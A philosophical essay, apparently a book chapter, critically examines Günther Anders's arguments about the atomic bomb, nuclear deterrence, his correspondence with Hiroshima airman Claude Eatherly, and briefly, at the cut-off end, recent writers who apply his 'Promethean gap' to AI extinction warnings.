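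Anders calls it "simply folly" to believe that some people are more competent than others on questions about the atomic bomb. His claim is defensible if it is limited to the moral question of whether anyone may put the whole of humanity at risk for a political aim. Experts have no special authority on that question, and everybody who bears the risk has a stake in it. But experts do know more than other people about what a bomb will do, how likely a radar is to give a false alarm, and how to check that a country is keeping a treaty. Anders does not separate these technical questions from the moral one. A reader who took him at his word would have no reason to trust a seismologist over a minister on whether a secret test had taken place.

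### Neither a means nor a deterrent

Anders then argues that the bomb belongs to no kind of thing. People who put it in any category treat it as one object among others and so understate it. He recommends describing it the way negative theology describes God, by saying only what it is not. The lack of a category is dangerous because people tend to deal with things they cannot classify by forgetting them. The American writer Jonathan Schell (1982) later made a similar point. He put "weapons" and "war" in quotation marks when he described how the bombs came about, because he thought their significance went far beyond war. By then there were some fifty thousand warheads, with the explosive power of about 1.6 million Hiroshima bombs.

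Anders argues in the H-bomb essay that the bomb is not a means, and in the Commandments he draws a practical conclusion from this. Nobody consults the public about the manufacture of refrigerators, toothpaste or pistols, and people accept this because such things are ordinary means. If the bomb is not one, they should not let anyone produce it without consulting them. He also warns against cheerful names, and calls it "intended fraud" that somebody had named an H-bomb explosion "Operation Grandpa".

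Defenders of deterrence answer that the bomb is a means, and that its purpose is to make sure nobody uses it. Anders calls them "more cunning seducers" and gives two replies. The first is that nobody has ever made an article whose only use is not being used. At best, owners sometimes did not need to use an article because the threat was enough. The second is that the United States had already used the bomb, at Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

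Neither reply is strong. Anders concedes that a threat is sometimes enough, which is most of what a defender of deterrence needs. And only one country had the bomb in 1945, so its use against Japan is little evidence of what happens when both sides can retaliate.

The evidence on the other side has grown. MSZ (1985), a radical German magazine, quotes a newspaper report in which President Ronald Reagan credited nuclear weapons with keeping the peace for forty years. They have now gone unused in war for more than eighty. Reagan's claim was too broad, because many wars were fought in those years. *Karl Jaspers on the Atomic Bomb and Responsibility* (Andrén, 2019) reports that Jaspers had already pointed to Korea and Indochina in his 1956 radio talk. But the superpowers did not fight each other directly, which is what deterrence is supposed to explain.

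How much does the record prove? Suppose the chance of nuclear war is the same every year and call it *p*. The chance of getting through *n* years without one is then

*S(n) = (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>*

If the yearly chance of nuclear war were 5 percent, the probability of having none in the 81 years from 1945 to 2026 would be less than 2 percent. With a yearly chance of 1 percent it would be about 44 percent, and with 0.1 percent about 92 percent. So the record is good evidence against the view, which many people held in the 1950s, that the weapons were bound to go off soon. But it hardly helps distinguish a yearly risk of 1 percent from one of 0.1 percent, and a risk of 1 percent would make nuclear war more likely than not within seventy years.

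Deterrence in the ordinary sense also cannot explain all of the restraint since 1945. The United States lost a war against North Vietnam, which had no nuclear weapons, without using any of its own. This was partly because it feared a wider war with the Soviet Union and China, and partly because officials in Washington felt that such weapons must not be used, which is close to what Anders was asking for.

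Anders only hints at his better argument against deterrence. A threat works if the other side believes it, and the surest way to be believed is to mean it. In the same year, Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, one of the eighteen physicists, asked, "Can one rely on bombs that one basically should not dare to throw?" (quoted in Andrén). A government that practises deterrence therefore has to train officers to be ready to launch the weapons, the act that Anders wants them to find impossible.

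The Commandments contain no advice for a government whose opponent keeps its bombs. Anders addresses "you" and "mankind", but a minister has to decide whether to disarm first, and if deterrence has been preventing a war, disarming first could lead to one.

### Jaspers and the price of refusing the bomb

Jaspers addressed this question in a long 1958 book, published in English as *The Future of Mankind*. He saw two dangers, the end of humanity and totalitarian rule, and his models for the second were Nazi Germany and Stalin's Soviet Union. He gave the two equal weight and refused to accept totalitarian rule in order to avoid the end of humanity. He considered life without freedom mere biological survival and held that people may stake their lives "for the sake of the life that is worth living". He thought the choice was real. In a 1961 letter, quoted in Bouvier's *Peur de la bombe atomique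 ou peur des Enfers ?* (2024), he wrote that without the atomic bomb Russia would occupy Europe within four to six weeks. Bouvier objects that Jaspers found the bomb monstrous in communist hands and acceptable in American ones.

The two philosophers agreed on much else. Jaspers also wanted people to be more afraid, and called for an "enlightened fear" that would shake them out of their complacency. He too believed that the danger would never go away, and that treaties would fail unless individuals changed first. Despite this agreement, Anders was hostile to him. Jaspers's book won the German booksellers' peace prize, and Hannah Arendt gave the speech in its honour. Anders told her in letters, which Grelz quotes, that the book sounded as if it had been "dictated" and that his own arguments were "starkly anti-Jasperian".

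His main objection was to the word "sacrifice". According to Bousquet, Anders held that someone who volunteers millions of people for death is committing murder. A person can sacrifice their own life for freedom but not other people's, and the dead in a nuclear war would include children, citizens of neutral countries and the very people living under the dictatorship. The political scientist Hans Morgenthau, who admired Jaspers's book, added in 1961 that people who die for a cause rely on others to live on and benefit from it or remember it. A war that left nobody alive would make such a death pointless, so on this view Jaspers's own ideal of sacrifice counts against his argument.

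Jaspers also does not take seriously enough the fact that dictatorships end, whereas extinction is permanent. The Soviet Union lasted until 1991, and people who had lived under it outlived it. Jaspers could reply that a government with modern technology might hold on to power forever, and in 1958, five years after Stalin's death, he had some reason to fear this. But that was a forecast, and a planner who risks everybody's life on it needs to be very sure it is right.

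Anders does not answer the strongest case for Jaspers's position. Statesmen choose between policies that make extinction and slavery more or less likely, not between certain extinction and certain slavery, and a policy that slightly lowers the risk of war may greatly raise the risk of conquest. "Murder" is the right word for starting the war, but it is less obviously right for keeping a weapon in the hope of never firing it, and Anders needs a separate argument to condemn that.

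### Tactical talk and Herman Kahn

Anders tells the reader to "sabotage" any discussion that treats the bomb from an exclusively tactical viewpoint, the demand most likely to annoy people in government. The reader should steer the conversation back to the menace that humanity has created for itself, even if he becomes a "laughing stock" and people call him politically immature. Anders argues that atomic weapons define the situation in which all politics happens, while tacticians imagine them as one factor among others. He concludes that the tacticians are the real dreamers, because they would destroy the ends they are trying to reach.

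Herman Kahn, an American strategist at the RAND Corporation, an institute funded largely by the US Air Force, took the opposite view in *On Thermonuclear War*, published in 1960, three years after Anders's Commandments. Kahn thought that people who refuse to calculate cannot prepare, and that horror was making them lump together very different outcomes. One of his tables lists "tragic but distinguishable" results of a war, from two million American dead and one year of economic recovery to 160 million dead and a century of recovery. In his view, a government that sees no difference between them will not build shelters and will have no reason to stop a war that has already begun.

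This is a serious problem for Anders because it follows from his own diagnosis. By his figures, a person can imagine ten deaths and repent only one, so we can neither imagine nor feel the difference between two million deaths and 160 million, though we can calculate it. In his tables, Kahn at least tries to take that difference into account, while Anders, who says that nobody can improve on "dead", treats the whole range as a single catastrophe.

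Anders could answer that ranking disasters by number doesn't hold anyone back from them, and that a strategist who has found the least bad nuclear war may come to think of it as an option. Morgenthau's change of mind lends this some support. In 1956 he argued that the United States must be ready to fight a limited atomic war, with enough force to avoid defeat but not so much that it provoked all-out retaliation. By the following decade, he had concluded that no such war would stay limited. Kahn's figures also left out the possibility, which scientists put forward only in the 1980s, that soot from burning cities might block sunlight and ruin harvests across the world. The resulting famine could kill people far from any target. Kahn could not have included an effect that nobody had yet described, but nothing in his tables indicated that they might omit the largest death toll.

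Still, some measures that have made an accidental war less likely came out of the kind of discussion Anders wanted to sabotage. Engineers put electronic locks on warheads, and in 1963 the two superpowers set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow. Anders targets only discussions that are "exclusively" tactical, so he need not object to people who work out such details while keeping the larger danger in view. But he gives them no credit, and a reader who followed his advice at every meeting would have made these measures harder to agree on.

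### Tests that are not experiments

In 1957, governments were telling the public that their bomb tests were only experiments. Anders repeated his argument that a test which spreads fallout over the globe is not an experiment. He added that such a test is usually meant to break out of the laboratory, since the designers want to find out how large they can make the explosion and the contaminated area. When officials said that nobody had yet decided to use the bomb, he replied that the decision had already been made with the tests, because they were affecting the health of later generations. He was also unimpressed by the "clean" bombs then under development, since he thought a government would use them only because it had dirty ones in reserve.

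Part of this argument has dated. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and moved their tests underground. An underground explosion is mostly contained, so by Anders's definition it comes much closer to being an experiment, although the bombs it helped to perfect were as dangerous as before.

### The maxims of things

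Anders condenses all his demands into one rule: people should have and use only those things whose built-in maxims could become their own maxims, and so the maxims of a general law. He adapts this from Immanuel Kant, for whom a maxim is the principle on which a person acts, and one may act only on a maxim that one could want everybody to follow. Anders applies this test to objects. He knows that "maxims of things" sounds odd, but he means that a tool is made for treating people in a certain way, and whoever uses it treats them in that way, whatever the user's private motives are.

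The hydrogen bomb kills everyone within its range, soldiers and infants alike, and its fallout harms people who live far away or are not yet born. The principle behind it is "When I am in conflict with a government, I will kill whoever lives in its cities, along with anyone downwind." Hardly anybody could adopt this as his own rule of conduct. It could not be a law for everyone either, because if all governments followed it in all their conflicts, soon no governments would be left, nor anyone for them to protect. The bomb therefore fails the test, and people should neither use it nor have it.

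The rule is designed for a world of co-agents. Anders says that if a high official in the nuclear programme examined his conscience, he would find nothing especially evil there. He is polite and hard-working, and he wants peace. Anders tells him to examine his instruments instead, where he would find "herostratism" on a cosmic scale. Herostratus was the Greek who burned down the temple of Artemis at Ephesus to make himself famous.

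The H-bomb essay contains an earlier version of the rule. Schraube, in *Anders, Günther*, calls it a new categorical imperative and translates it as a rule to "have only those things" whose maxims could become maxims for one's own actions. It does not mention a general law, so it would not forbid Herostratus a firebomb, whose maxim he would gladly adopt. The later version would forbid it, because he would have to want everyone to burn temples, including any built to honour him.

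In the second volume of his main book, Anders wrote a bitter version of the formula: act so that the maxim of your action could be that of the apparatus to which you belong. Grelz presents this as a broader application of his imperative, but the philosopher Konrad Paul Liessmann, whom she quotes, gives a better account. He reads Anders as describing the command that machines in effect already impose on people, the reverse of the one Anders wanted people to obey.

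The rule is less helpful with things that have more than one use. A kitchen knife can cut bread or kill someone, and an aircraft can carry bombs or flour. Anders doesn't explain how to find the one maxim in such a thing, and the bomb is an easy case because it has so few uses besides destruction.

A defender of deterrence would also describe the bomb's maxim differently, as "I will destroy you if you attack me." This sounds more like something a decent person could accept. Yet the governments that follow it do not want it to be a general law. Since 1968 most of the world has joined a treaty that lets five countries keep their nuclear weapons for the time being and forbids the other members to acquire any, and the five have worked hard to preserve this arrangement. They would argue, correctly, that more bombs in more hands would mean more accidents. But they are still making an exception for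 themselves, which is what Kant's test is supposed to detect.

### Why abolition would not end the danger

In the last part of the essay, Anders considers the victories the movement against the bomb might win and finds each insufficient. Governments might stop testing, but perhaps only because they already had all the bombs they needed and saw no sense in making humanity "deader than dead". They might stop producing bombs but keep the old ones. Even if they destroyed every bomb, people would still know how to make new ones. Burning the blueprints would not help either. Anders compares them to Plato's ideas, the eternal patterns that physical things only copy. He concludes that people cannot aim to be rid of the bomb, since they "cannot help having it". They can only aim never to use it, and they have to renew that decision every day for as long as there are people.

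In the "Theses", Anders called this condition the "Time of the End" and said that humanity must prevent it from becoming the "End of Time". He argued that the possibility of self-extinction could end only with extinction, so this age will be the last even if it goes on forever.

His first prediction came true quickly, since the powers that signed the test ban of 1963 went on building warheads. The strategist Thomas Schelling had reached the same conclusion about knowledge in 1961, writing that man's capacity for self-destruction "cannot be eradicated" because "he knows too much!" For a strategist, though, this can be a reason to keep some bombs. In a world that had abolished them, the first country to rebuild a few would have an enormous advantage, and in a crisis every government would be tempted to rebuild first. Anders does not discuss this race, but he could reply that it shows why a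 treaty without a change of heart is not enough.

The blueprint argument is also hard to reconcile with the rule about things. Anders commands people to have only what passes the test, but two pages later he says that they cannot help having the bomb, and nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. Separating two senses of "having" resolves the problem. The rule requires people to get rid of the warheads, which they can do, but they will still have the knowledge of how to build them and will need restraint in using it.

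But once the two senses are distinguished, abolition looks much better than Anders allows. A government that has only the blueprints cannot launch a bomb by mistake. It would need months or years to rebuild its arsenal, and during that time inspectors could notice, allies could object and ministers could reconsider. The knowledge itself may also be less durable than a Platonic idea. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in 1995 that weapons designers depend on skills they learn from one another and never fully write down, so these skills could fade if nobody practised them. South Africa built six bombs in the 1980s and then dismantled them. Some of its engineers presumably remembered how to build them, but dismantling the bombs still made a considerable difference to the country's neighbours.

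Anders is right that the danger would not fall to zero, and even a small danger, if it stays constant, makes nuclear war almost certain over a long enough period. With a yearly chance of 0.1 percent, humanity has only about a 37 percent chance of getting through a thousand years without one. If people halved the yearly chance every century, however, their chance of never having a nuclear war would be about 82 percent. Each generation would therefore have to become better at restraint than the one before, rather than merely as resolved, and for that it would need inspectors and locks as well as a conscience.

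## The letters to Claude Eatherly and the dispute over his guilt

Anders had told people to train their moral imagination, but he could not point to anyone who had done so. In 1959 he thought he had found such a person in Claude Eatherly, a former Air Force major in a veterans' hospital in Waco, Texas. Eatherly had taken part in the attack on Hiroshima and could not put it behind him. The two men wrote to each other for two years, and the letters made Eatherly known around the world. Journalists then investigated Eatherly's life and came to doubt much of what Anders had said about him.

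### The weather plane

On 6 August 1945 Eatherly, then 26, flew the *Straight Flush*, a weather plane that went ahead of the attack because the bomber's crew had orders to aim by eye. Other planes checked the sky over Kokura and Nagasaki, the alternative targets. Eatherly found little cloud over Hiroshima, had his crew radio a short report that ended with the advice to bomb the primary target, and turned back. The *Enola Gay*, under Colonel Paul Tibbets, dropped the bomb at 8.15. According to Time's *Atom-Age Martyr*, Eatherly did not see it explode.

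Bellafiore notes in Compact that the flight was routine. Eatherly's report mattered less than people later supposed, because if cloud had covered Hiroshima, the bomber would probably have gone on to one of the other cities. Eatherly therefore helped decide where the bomb fell more than whether it fell. Suri (2025), in *80 years after Hiroshima, the legacy of a Texas pilot lives on*, cites an estimate by Anne Harrington, who teaches international relations at Cardiff University, that about ninety people took part in the two atomic raids. Eatherly was one of them, and a clear example of what Anders called a co-agent.

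### Breakdowns and robberies

Eatherly left the Air Force in 1947 and became a salesman for an oil company in Houston. In 1950 he took an overdose of sleeping pills in a New Orleans hotel, then spent six weeks in the Waco hospital. Over the next nine years he forged cheques, broke into post offices and held up shops, sometimes leaving without the money. One court jailed him, but others sent him back for treatment, including six months of insulin injections. He cut his wrist in a second suicide attempt, and his wife later divorced him. In January 1957 the Veterans Administration, which ran the hospital, rated him completely disabled by a mental illness connected with his service.

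That April *Newsweek* picked up Eatherly's story under the title "Hero in Handcuffs". He robbed another shop in March 1959, and this time the magazine quoted a psychiatrist who thought he was trying to make society punish him for a "self-imagined 'wrong'". According to Bauer's *Schuldlos schuldig im Zeitalter technischer Fernwirkungen* (2018), Anders's partner came across the story and urged him to write to Eatherly at once.

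### The search for a repentant airman

Costello (2014) argues in *Publishing Words to Prevent Them from Becoming True*, which draws on Anders's unpublished letters, that Anders had been looking for a man like Eatherly. Anders believed that philosophy should start from particular cases. In Japan he had visited Yaizu, the home port of Aikichi Kuboyama, who had died after the American bomb test of 1954. Some people estimated that 15,000 marched there, and Anders counted more demonstrators than in the large city of Kyoto. He wondered how anyone could rouse cities that had no victim like Kuboyama. He also wanted to find someone who had helped to cause such deaths and had suffered mentally as a result.

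Hardly any of the airmen repented. Tibbets defended the raid all his life and said, "I didn't invent the bomb, I just dropped the damn thing." In the H-bomb essay, Anders had used a newspaper story about a bomber pilot who withdrew to a monastery. Robert Jungk, in his foreword to the letters, says that a similar story about one of the Hiroshima pilots was a myth, and that the man had become the director of a chocolate factory. Jungk nevertheless calls the rumour "more true than reality" because somebody ought to have repented, a way of thinking that makes people unlikely to check the next such story carefully.

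### The first letter

Anders wrote to Eatherly on 3 June 1959. His letter is the first of 71 in *Burning Conscience* (Eatherly and Anders, 1962), some of them to or from other people. Anders told him that technology now allows people to be used "like screws in a machine" in actions whose effects they cannot see or imagine, and which they would reject if they could. They then become "guiltlessly guilty". Anders called Eatherly a teacher because this had happened to him and could happen to anybody else tomorrow.

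Anders refused to console Eatherly. He thought the doctors were already doing that by treating Eatherly's reaction as an illness so that they need not judge the bombing. But Anders himself took comfort from Eatherly's inability to get over it. Nobody can repent 200,000 deaths, he wrote (the usual estimate for Hiroshima by the end of 1945 is about 140,000), so Eatherly's attempt was bound to fail. Yet by trying, Eatherly showed that a man who had once worked as part of the machine could still have a conscience. Anders contrasted him with Joe Stiborik, the radar operator of the *Enola Gay*, for whom it had been "just a bigger bomb", and with President Truman, who had said in an interview that he felt no pangs of conscience.

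Anders also explained the robberies. His country had praised Eatherly for the one thing he felt guilty about, so he committed acts that it did recognise as crimes. This would account for the money he left behind. However, a man who wanted to be punished might be expected to refuse an insanity defence, and Eatherly's lawyers used one more than once. (A sick defendant may not have much control over his lawyers.)

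Nothing Eatherly did could have counted against this interpretation. Anders took Eatherly's distress as a sign of moral health, and when Eatherly lost his temper in hospital, Anders replied that "only the abnormal do not behave abnormally" in such a situation. Anders also took the other airmen's calm as proof that they had suppressed what they knew. He was right that Truman's easy conscience did not make him innocent, but by the same reasoning the bombing was not wrong just because Eatherly felt guilty about it.

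Someone can also feel no remorse about the bomb without being blind to the deaths it caused. Costello quotes the literary scholar Paul Fussell, who was an infantryman in 1945 and felt mainly relief at the news of Hiroshima, because he would not have to invade Japan. Planners had estimated that an invasion might kill or wound half a million Allied soldiers and kill a million Japanese. Fussell may have been wrong that the bomb and an invasion were the only choices, but he had thought about the dead on both sides and reached a judgement. Anders's theory does not account for someone who does that and is still glad about the bomb.

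### Guilt without fault

In 1976 the English philosopher Bernard Williams described a case that helps explain the phrase "guiltlessly guilty", which sounds like a contradiction. A lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. Nobody should blame him, yet we would think it strange if he felt no worse than a bystander, because he was the one driving. Williams called the driver's feeling agent-regret.

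Eatherly's case is different because the people who sent him meant to destroy a city, whereas the driver had an accident. Eatherly also knew more than Anders's word "unknowingly" suggests. Two days before the raid, William Parsons, the naval officer in charge of the weapon, told the crews that it would probably destroy almost everything within three miles. Parsons did not say that it was atomic, but Eatherly could have worked out what his own report would mean for the people below him. Anders's phrase better fits the workers at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, who sat at control panels separating uranium for the bomb. Hardly any of them were told what the uranium was for.

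Bauer argues that guiltless guilt has since become a general condition, because people connected by networks set off effects that nobody can trace back to them. On his reading, the letters show both that an individual cannot really answer for such effects and that Eatherly became accountable again through remorse. These claims are hard to reconcile, because if Eatherly had no responsibility at all, his remorse was a mistake. It makes more sense to say that he had a small share of the responsibility and admitted it through remorse.

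### The message to Hiroshima

Anders ended his first letter by suggesting that Eatherly write to the people of Hiroshima on the next anniversary of the bombing and tell them that he had not known what he was doing, but now did. Eatherly later said he had written to them, told them he had given the "go ahead", and asked them to forgive him.

That summer he received a letter from thirty people who called themselves girls of Hiroshima and had scars from the bomb. They told him they felt no enmity towards him and had come to think of him as "also a victim of war like us". Some mentioned the kindness of American Quakers, who had taken in a group of young women from the city while they had surgery. Costello treats the letter as a response to Eatherly's message. However, it is dated 24 July, and on 22 July Anders was still offering to send a telegram in Eatherly's name. The letter also mentions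 that the girls had heard about his suffering, but not that they had received a message from him. They may have read about him in a newspaper.

Whatever prompted the girls' letter, it was generous, and it gave Anders what he most wanted. He had written in his Hiroshima diary that modern weapons keep the person who strikes and the person who is struck from seeing each other, and now the two sides were at least writing to each other. But we cannot judge from the girls' forgiveness how much Eatherly had to be forgiven for, or what he really felt.

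### The campaign over his confinement

Eatherly expected to leave the hospital in September 1959, but he told Anders that officials in Washington had refused him leave and that his doctor said the publicity was one of the reasons. In January 1960 he smuggled a letter out of a ward for violent patients, where the staff had put him before he tried to run away. In April he asked for his release, and his brother applied to a court to keep him in the hospital. Two doctors testified in May that he was still ill. He escaped in October, and in January 1961 another court sent him back.

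Anders believed the Air Force wanted to silence a critic, and he compared the affair to the case of Alfred Dreyfus, the French officer whom a military court wrongly convicted of treason in 1894. The Air Force is unlikely to have welcomed the publicity. But nearly all the evidence for a political motive comes from Eatherly, who also said that his brother had admitted to being under pressure. The doctors had a non-political reason to be careful, because Eatherly had repeatedly held up shops. Jungk quotes a reporter who praised Eatherly's composure at the January 1961 hearing, but concedes that a colleague at the same newspaper had the opposite impression.

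Anders asked for an examination by independent psychiatrists, which would have been the best way to settle the matter. He collected signatures from Bertrand Russell and the physicist Max Born, among others. Gordon Allport, a Harvard psychologist who had studied under Anders's father, agreed to write to the hospital but would not say whether Eatherly was sane. Then Eatherly decided to cooperate with his doctors, and Anders told him that the signatures could now "peacefully sleep in my files". Soon afterwards Eatherly walked out of the hospital again and hid in Galveston, Texas.

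### The opposite of Eichmann

In May 1960, Israeli agents captured Adolf Eichmann, the SS officer who had organised the deportation of Jews to the extermination camps. Eichmann called himself a cog in a machine. Carolyn Taratko, writing for the blog of the *Journal of the History of Ideas*, explains that this excuse mattered to Anders because Eatherly could have used it too but had refused.

In an open letter to President Kennedy, Anders called Eatherly "the Anti-Eichmann" and asked the president to look at the case again. He conceded that Eatherly had committed the robberies but said that they "assume sense" once interpreted. He also wrote that "to be blameless in private life is child's play", because custom largely takes the place of conscience at home, and that people need courage when a powerful institution expects them to join in. Anders told Eatherly that he expected the letter to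 "expire in the wastebasket of a secretary's secretary", but Harvard professors circulated copies, and he thought this had already changed the situation. Born feared that the letter had done Eatherly more harm than good.

The comparison with Eichmann is striking, but it covers only what the two men said afterwards. If a person becomes guilty by doing his part in a machine and innocent by not seeing the whole, Eichmann could also claim to be guiltlessly guilty. That claim fails because he knew that the people on his trains were going to their deaths, organised the transports for years, and pressed for more of them. Eatherly made one flight, and he would not have been another Eichmann even if he had never felt regret, so Anders did not need Eatherly's remorse to distinguish the two men.

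### Huie, Dugger and Elliott

Anders and his allies were careless with facts. Russell wrote in the *New Statesman* that Eatherly had "dropped the bomb on Hiroshima", and a reader complained. Anders replied to Russell that it made no moral difference who had pushed which button. Costello points out that both sides used the division of labour as it suited them. Tibbets used his limited role as an excuse, while Eatherly's critics used Eatherly's to deny that he had anything to feel guilty about.

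In 1964 the American journalist William Bradford Huie published *The Hiroshima Pilot*, for which he had gone to the military and hospital records and interviewed Eatherly's friends, family and crew. He concluded that the remorse was largely an invention. In his view Eatherly resented the fame of the *Enola Gay*'s crew, and after newspapers and peace campaigners offered him the part of a martyr, he took it. Huie's account differs from Jungk's on nearly every episode:

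| Episode | Jungk's foreword | Huie's account, as Time summarises it |
|---|---|---|
| War service before Hiroshima | Thirteen months of patrols over the Pacific, ending in a breakdown in 1943 | Service inside the United States until the Air Force picked his unit for the atomic raids |
| Departure from the Air Force in 1947 | He left the service, then left the country in disgust at its politics | The Air Force eased him out for cheating in an exam, and he joined a plot to invade Cuba |
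| Nights at home | He saw the faces of people burning | His wife said he slept like a log |
| Hold-ups | He wanted to discredit the idea of the war hero | He wanted attention |

Huie had records for some of this, while Jungk cites none, but Huie was also arguing for one side. In *The Eatherly Case*, a Commentary review of all three books about the affair, George Elliott calls Huie's method "a case for the prosecution" and mentions that Huie paid $500 for letters that gave him access to Eatherly's service records. Huie was shocked by how campaigners had used an unhappy man, but his own book exposed Eatherly to ridicule.

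Ronnie Dugger, a liberal Texan journalist who knew Eatherly well, corrected both sides in *Dark Star* (1967). He showed, for instance, that Eatherly had cheated on the exam so oddly that he was almost certain to be caught, which looks more like the act of a troubled man than of a schemer. But Dugger did not doubt that Eatherly had at times been insane, and he thought officials had mostly treated him decently. He saw Eatherly's work for peace as a mixture of vanity and real concern.

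Elliott thought Dugger's book the best of the three, though sentimental. He was harder on Anders, whom he accused of turning Eatherly into "the archetypal martyr of our age" based on magazine reports and Eatherly's own unreliable letters. He said neither Anders nor his allies had bothered to check the plain facts directly.

This last charge is not quite fair. In December 1959 Anders sent Eatherly a numbered list of questions about his discharge, his trials and his legal position. He also wrote to Eatherly's brother, and asked one of the doctors whether his picture of Eatherly was "incomplete, maybe even distorted". Neither the brother nor the doctor answered. But Anders had let newspapers around the world print his first letter and Eatherly's reply before he asked these questions, so he already had a public position to defend.

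### How far the letters can be trusted

Anders edited Eatherly's letters before publishing them. He says he added only small words and paragraph breaks and calls the changes inessential, but he admits they altered the impression Eatherly makes as a writer. Costello found that Anders's control went further. In 1959 Anders had warned Eatherly never to play himself in a film, because it would turn a real man into a character. But when they met in Mexico in 1962 to record an interview, Anders heavily edited Eatherly's statement and proposed that they rehearse until Eatherly had mastered his "part".

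Even in the printed letters, Eatherly gives more than one explanation of his crimes. In April 1960 he told a lawyers' organisation that he had committed them "in a confused state seeking punishment for myself". Five weeks later he described them to Anders as a method of rebellion against war, the only one that could have made people understand. The first explanation resembles what his psychiatrist had said. The second makes the crimes sound deliberate, and Anders interprets it in a footnote to mean that Eatherly had sacrificed his morality for moral reasons. People often have mixed motives and understand them only later, but by this time others had been telling Eatherly why he behaved as he did for at least three years.

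The most important question is whether Eatherly felt remorse before 1957, when the newspapers made him a symbol. Jungk writes that Eatherly had been sending banknotes to Hiroshima in envelopes since before 1950. That would be strong evidence of earlier remorse, but Jungk names nobody who received the money. When Huie's book came out, Anders tried to trace the pacifists who had first met Eatherly in 1957. He planned a reply called *Debunking the Debunker* but never finished it.

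Eatherly's suicide attempt in 1950 and his disability rating in January 1957 both came before the magazine story, so Huie's theory that he wanted fame does not explain his illness. But they do not show that Hiroshima caused it. He had also lost his career, and his wife had miscarried an abnormal foetus. According to Elliott, he had flown into the cloud of a test explosion at Bikini in 1946, and doctors later found that many of his sperm were abnormal. Time dates his heavy drinking and bad cheques to the period when he feared that radiation had harmed him. If that fear made him ill, the bomb did harm him, but not through the guilt that Anders described.

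Harrington, who spoke to Suri for the eightieth anniversary, thinks Eatherly's remorse was profound. Suri's article mentions the exam and the Cuban plot, and she acknowledges that people suspected Eatherly of pretending. But she stresses that he was the only participant to struggle publicly and at length with what he had done, and the only one to apologise formally to the Japanese. He kept returning to the subject for years, which is a good reason to reject the view that he was simply a fraud. But the apology followed Anders's letter, so it does not show when the remorse began. Eatherly still seems most likely to have had the mixture of vanity and real concern that Dugger described, along with an illness that had several causes.

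### What depends on his remorse

Anders's analysis of divided action still holds despite all of this. Even if Eatherly invented every nightmare, he flew over a city, reported on the clouds and went home, and the city burned. Dieter E. Zimmer made a related point in the German weekly *Die Zeit* in 1964, in an article that Bauer quotes. He wrote that an ambitious reporter and the outlets that passed the story on had each altered it only a little, but that television had turned Eatherly's life into a tear-jerker and film people had dramatised it beyond recognition. Zimmer thought Anders was right about the new kind of person caught up in processes too large for his imagination, but he believed such people were everywhere and Eatherly was not a special case.

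The airmen who felt no remorse are better evidence for this analysis, but they also reveal a weakness in it. Tibbets recalled that Truman once told him, "I'm the guy who sent you", and said to refer anybody who gave him a hard time to the president. Truman, then, did claim responsibility for the bombing. Dividing the work had hidden from many people lower down who was responsible, but it had not eliminated that responsibility, although Anders sometimes suggests it had.

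Anders's claim that conscience can catch up with such a deed depends on Eatherly. His case supports the claim only if Eatherly's distress was remorse and came from an effort to imagine the dead, and neither is certain. If both are true, one of about ninety participants made the attempt, and by Anders's own account he failed to complete it. The Commandments call on people to imagine a nuclear war beforehand, while they can still refuse to take part. Eatherly was trying to grasp something he had already done, so his case could not show that anyone can do this.

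It also made Eatherly a discouraging example to follow. In March 1964 police in Galveston arrested him again, for a robbery with a toy gun. Anders blamed Huie's book. Elliott disliked what Anders had done, but thought the friendship had given Eatherly a purpose and that he was getting along better than before. By the end of 1965 Eatherly was living fairly normally.

One idea in the letters does not depend on whether Eatherly was truly repentant. In July 1959 he asked whether nuclear scientists might all refuse to work on weapons. Anders doubted it. He replied that most people who refrain from killing an annoying neighbour do so less from love of humanity than from fear of breaking a taboo, and that campaigners had to work with "real creatures" rather than ideal ones. They should therefore create a public opinion so hostile to the bomb that even people "without imagination" would behave as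 if they had some. Anders had demanded in the Commandments that everyone widen their imagination. Here he allows that enough people might refuse to build the weapons even if most of them never imagine what the weapons do.

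## The view that AI extinction warnings repeat Anders's diagnosis

Anders developed his diagnosis for the hydrogen bomb, but if he was right about the Promethean gap, any sufficiently powerful invention should produce the same blindness. In 2026 several writers argued that AI is such an invention, although only some of them were writing about extinction.

### Extinction or loss of judgement

Robert Bellafiore, an editor at an American think tank, takes this view furthest. Technology enthusiasts often admit that an invention seems frightening but promise that everyone will get used to it. Bellafiore writes in Compact that this getting used to it was what terrified Anders, because people then stop thinking about the danger and may "sleepwalk into disaster". But he has two different disasters in mind. Everybody could die, or people could merge with machines or give way to them, which he calls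 the end of "the human world". He explains the wish to merge by Promethean shame, which people hope to escape by becoming machines themselves. So they build better machines, and then feel even more ashamed. Even if he is right about this wish, it is not evidence that AI will kill anyone.

The philosopher Sasha Mudd also writes about extinction in *The sirens of the AI apocalypse*. She starts from a *New York Times* editorial that responded to Coxon's resignation by saying that society can restrain a dangerous innovation "once it decides to". She objects that people must first recognise that a promising invention contains a threat serious enough to justify restraint. The editorial leaves out this step, which the Promethean gap might prevent. Her version is more useful than Bellafiore's because it uses the gap to explain why a published danger may not lead to a decision.

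Other recent admirers of Anders claim much less. Clive Webb mentions AI only in passing, saying in *Günther Anders (1902-1992)* that long before AI became an everyday subject, Anders warned of powers that societies could not understand or control. A 2026 reviewer in Public Discourse sees the threat less in weapons than in how technology changes what it means to be human. He describes a two-day meeting where technologists spoke on the first day and left before the philosophers and religious leaders spoke on the second. He thinks Anders's appeal to feeling is too vague to correct this and recommends Christian metaphysics.

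"Technological Totalitarianism", in Political Theology, describes a "philosophical obsolescence" in which people go on living but measure themselves by machines and lose the habit of taking responsibility. It adds that a society that treats people as machine parts may end by killing those it no longer needs. "Günther Anders as Prophet", from the Political Theology Network, places today's readers at "the same precipice of possible destruction" as in 1956, but the destruction it describes would come from war and climate change. It presents AI mainly as a false promise of rescue, and says that AI's demand for electricity makes both dangers worse.

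Of all these writers, only Bellafiore and Mudd connect Anders directly to the warnings of extinction.

### How the parallel works

The best argument for this view is that the pattern Anders described seventy years ago, without knowing anything about modern AI, now seems to have recurred. The match is closer on some points than on others.

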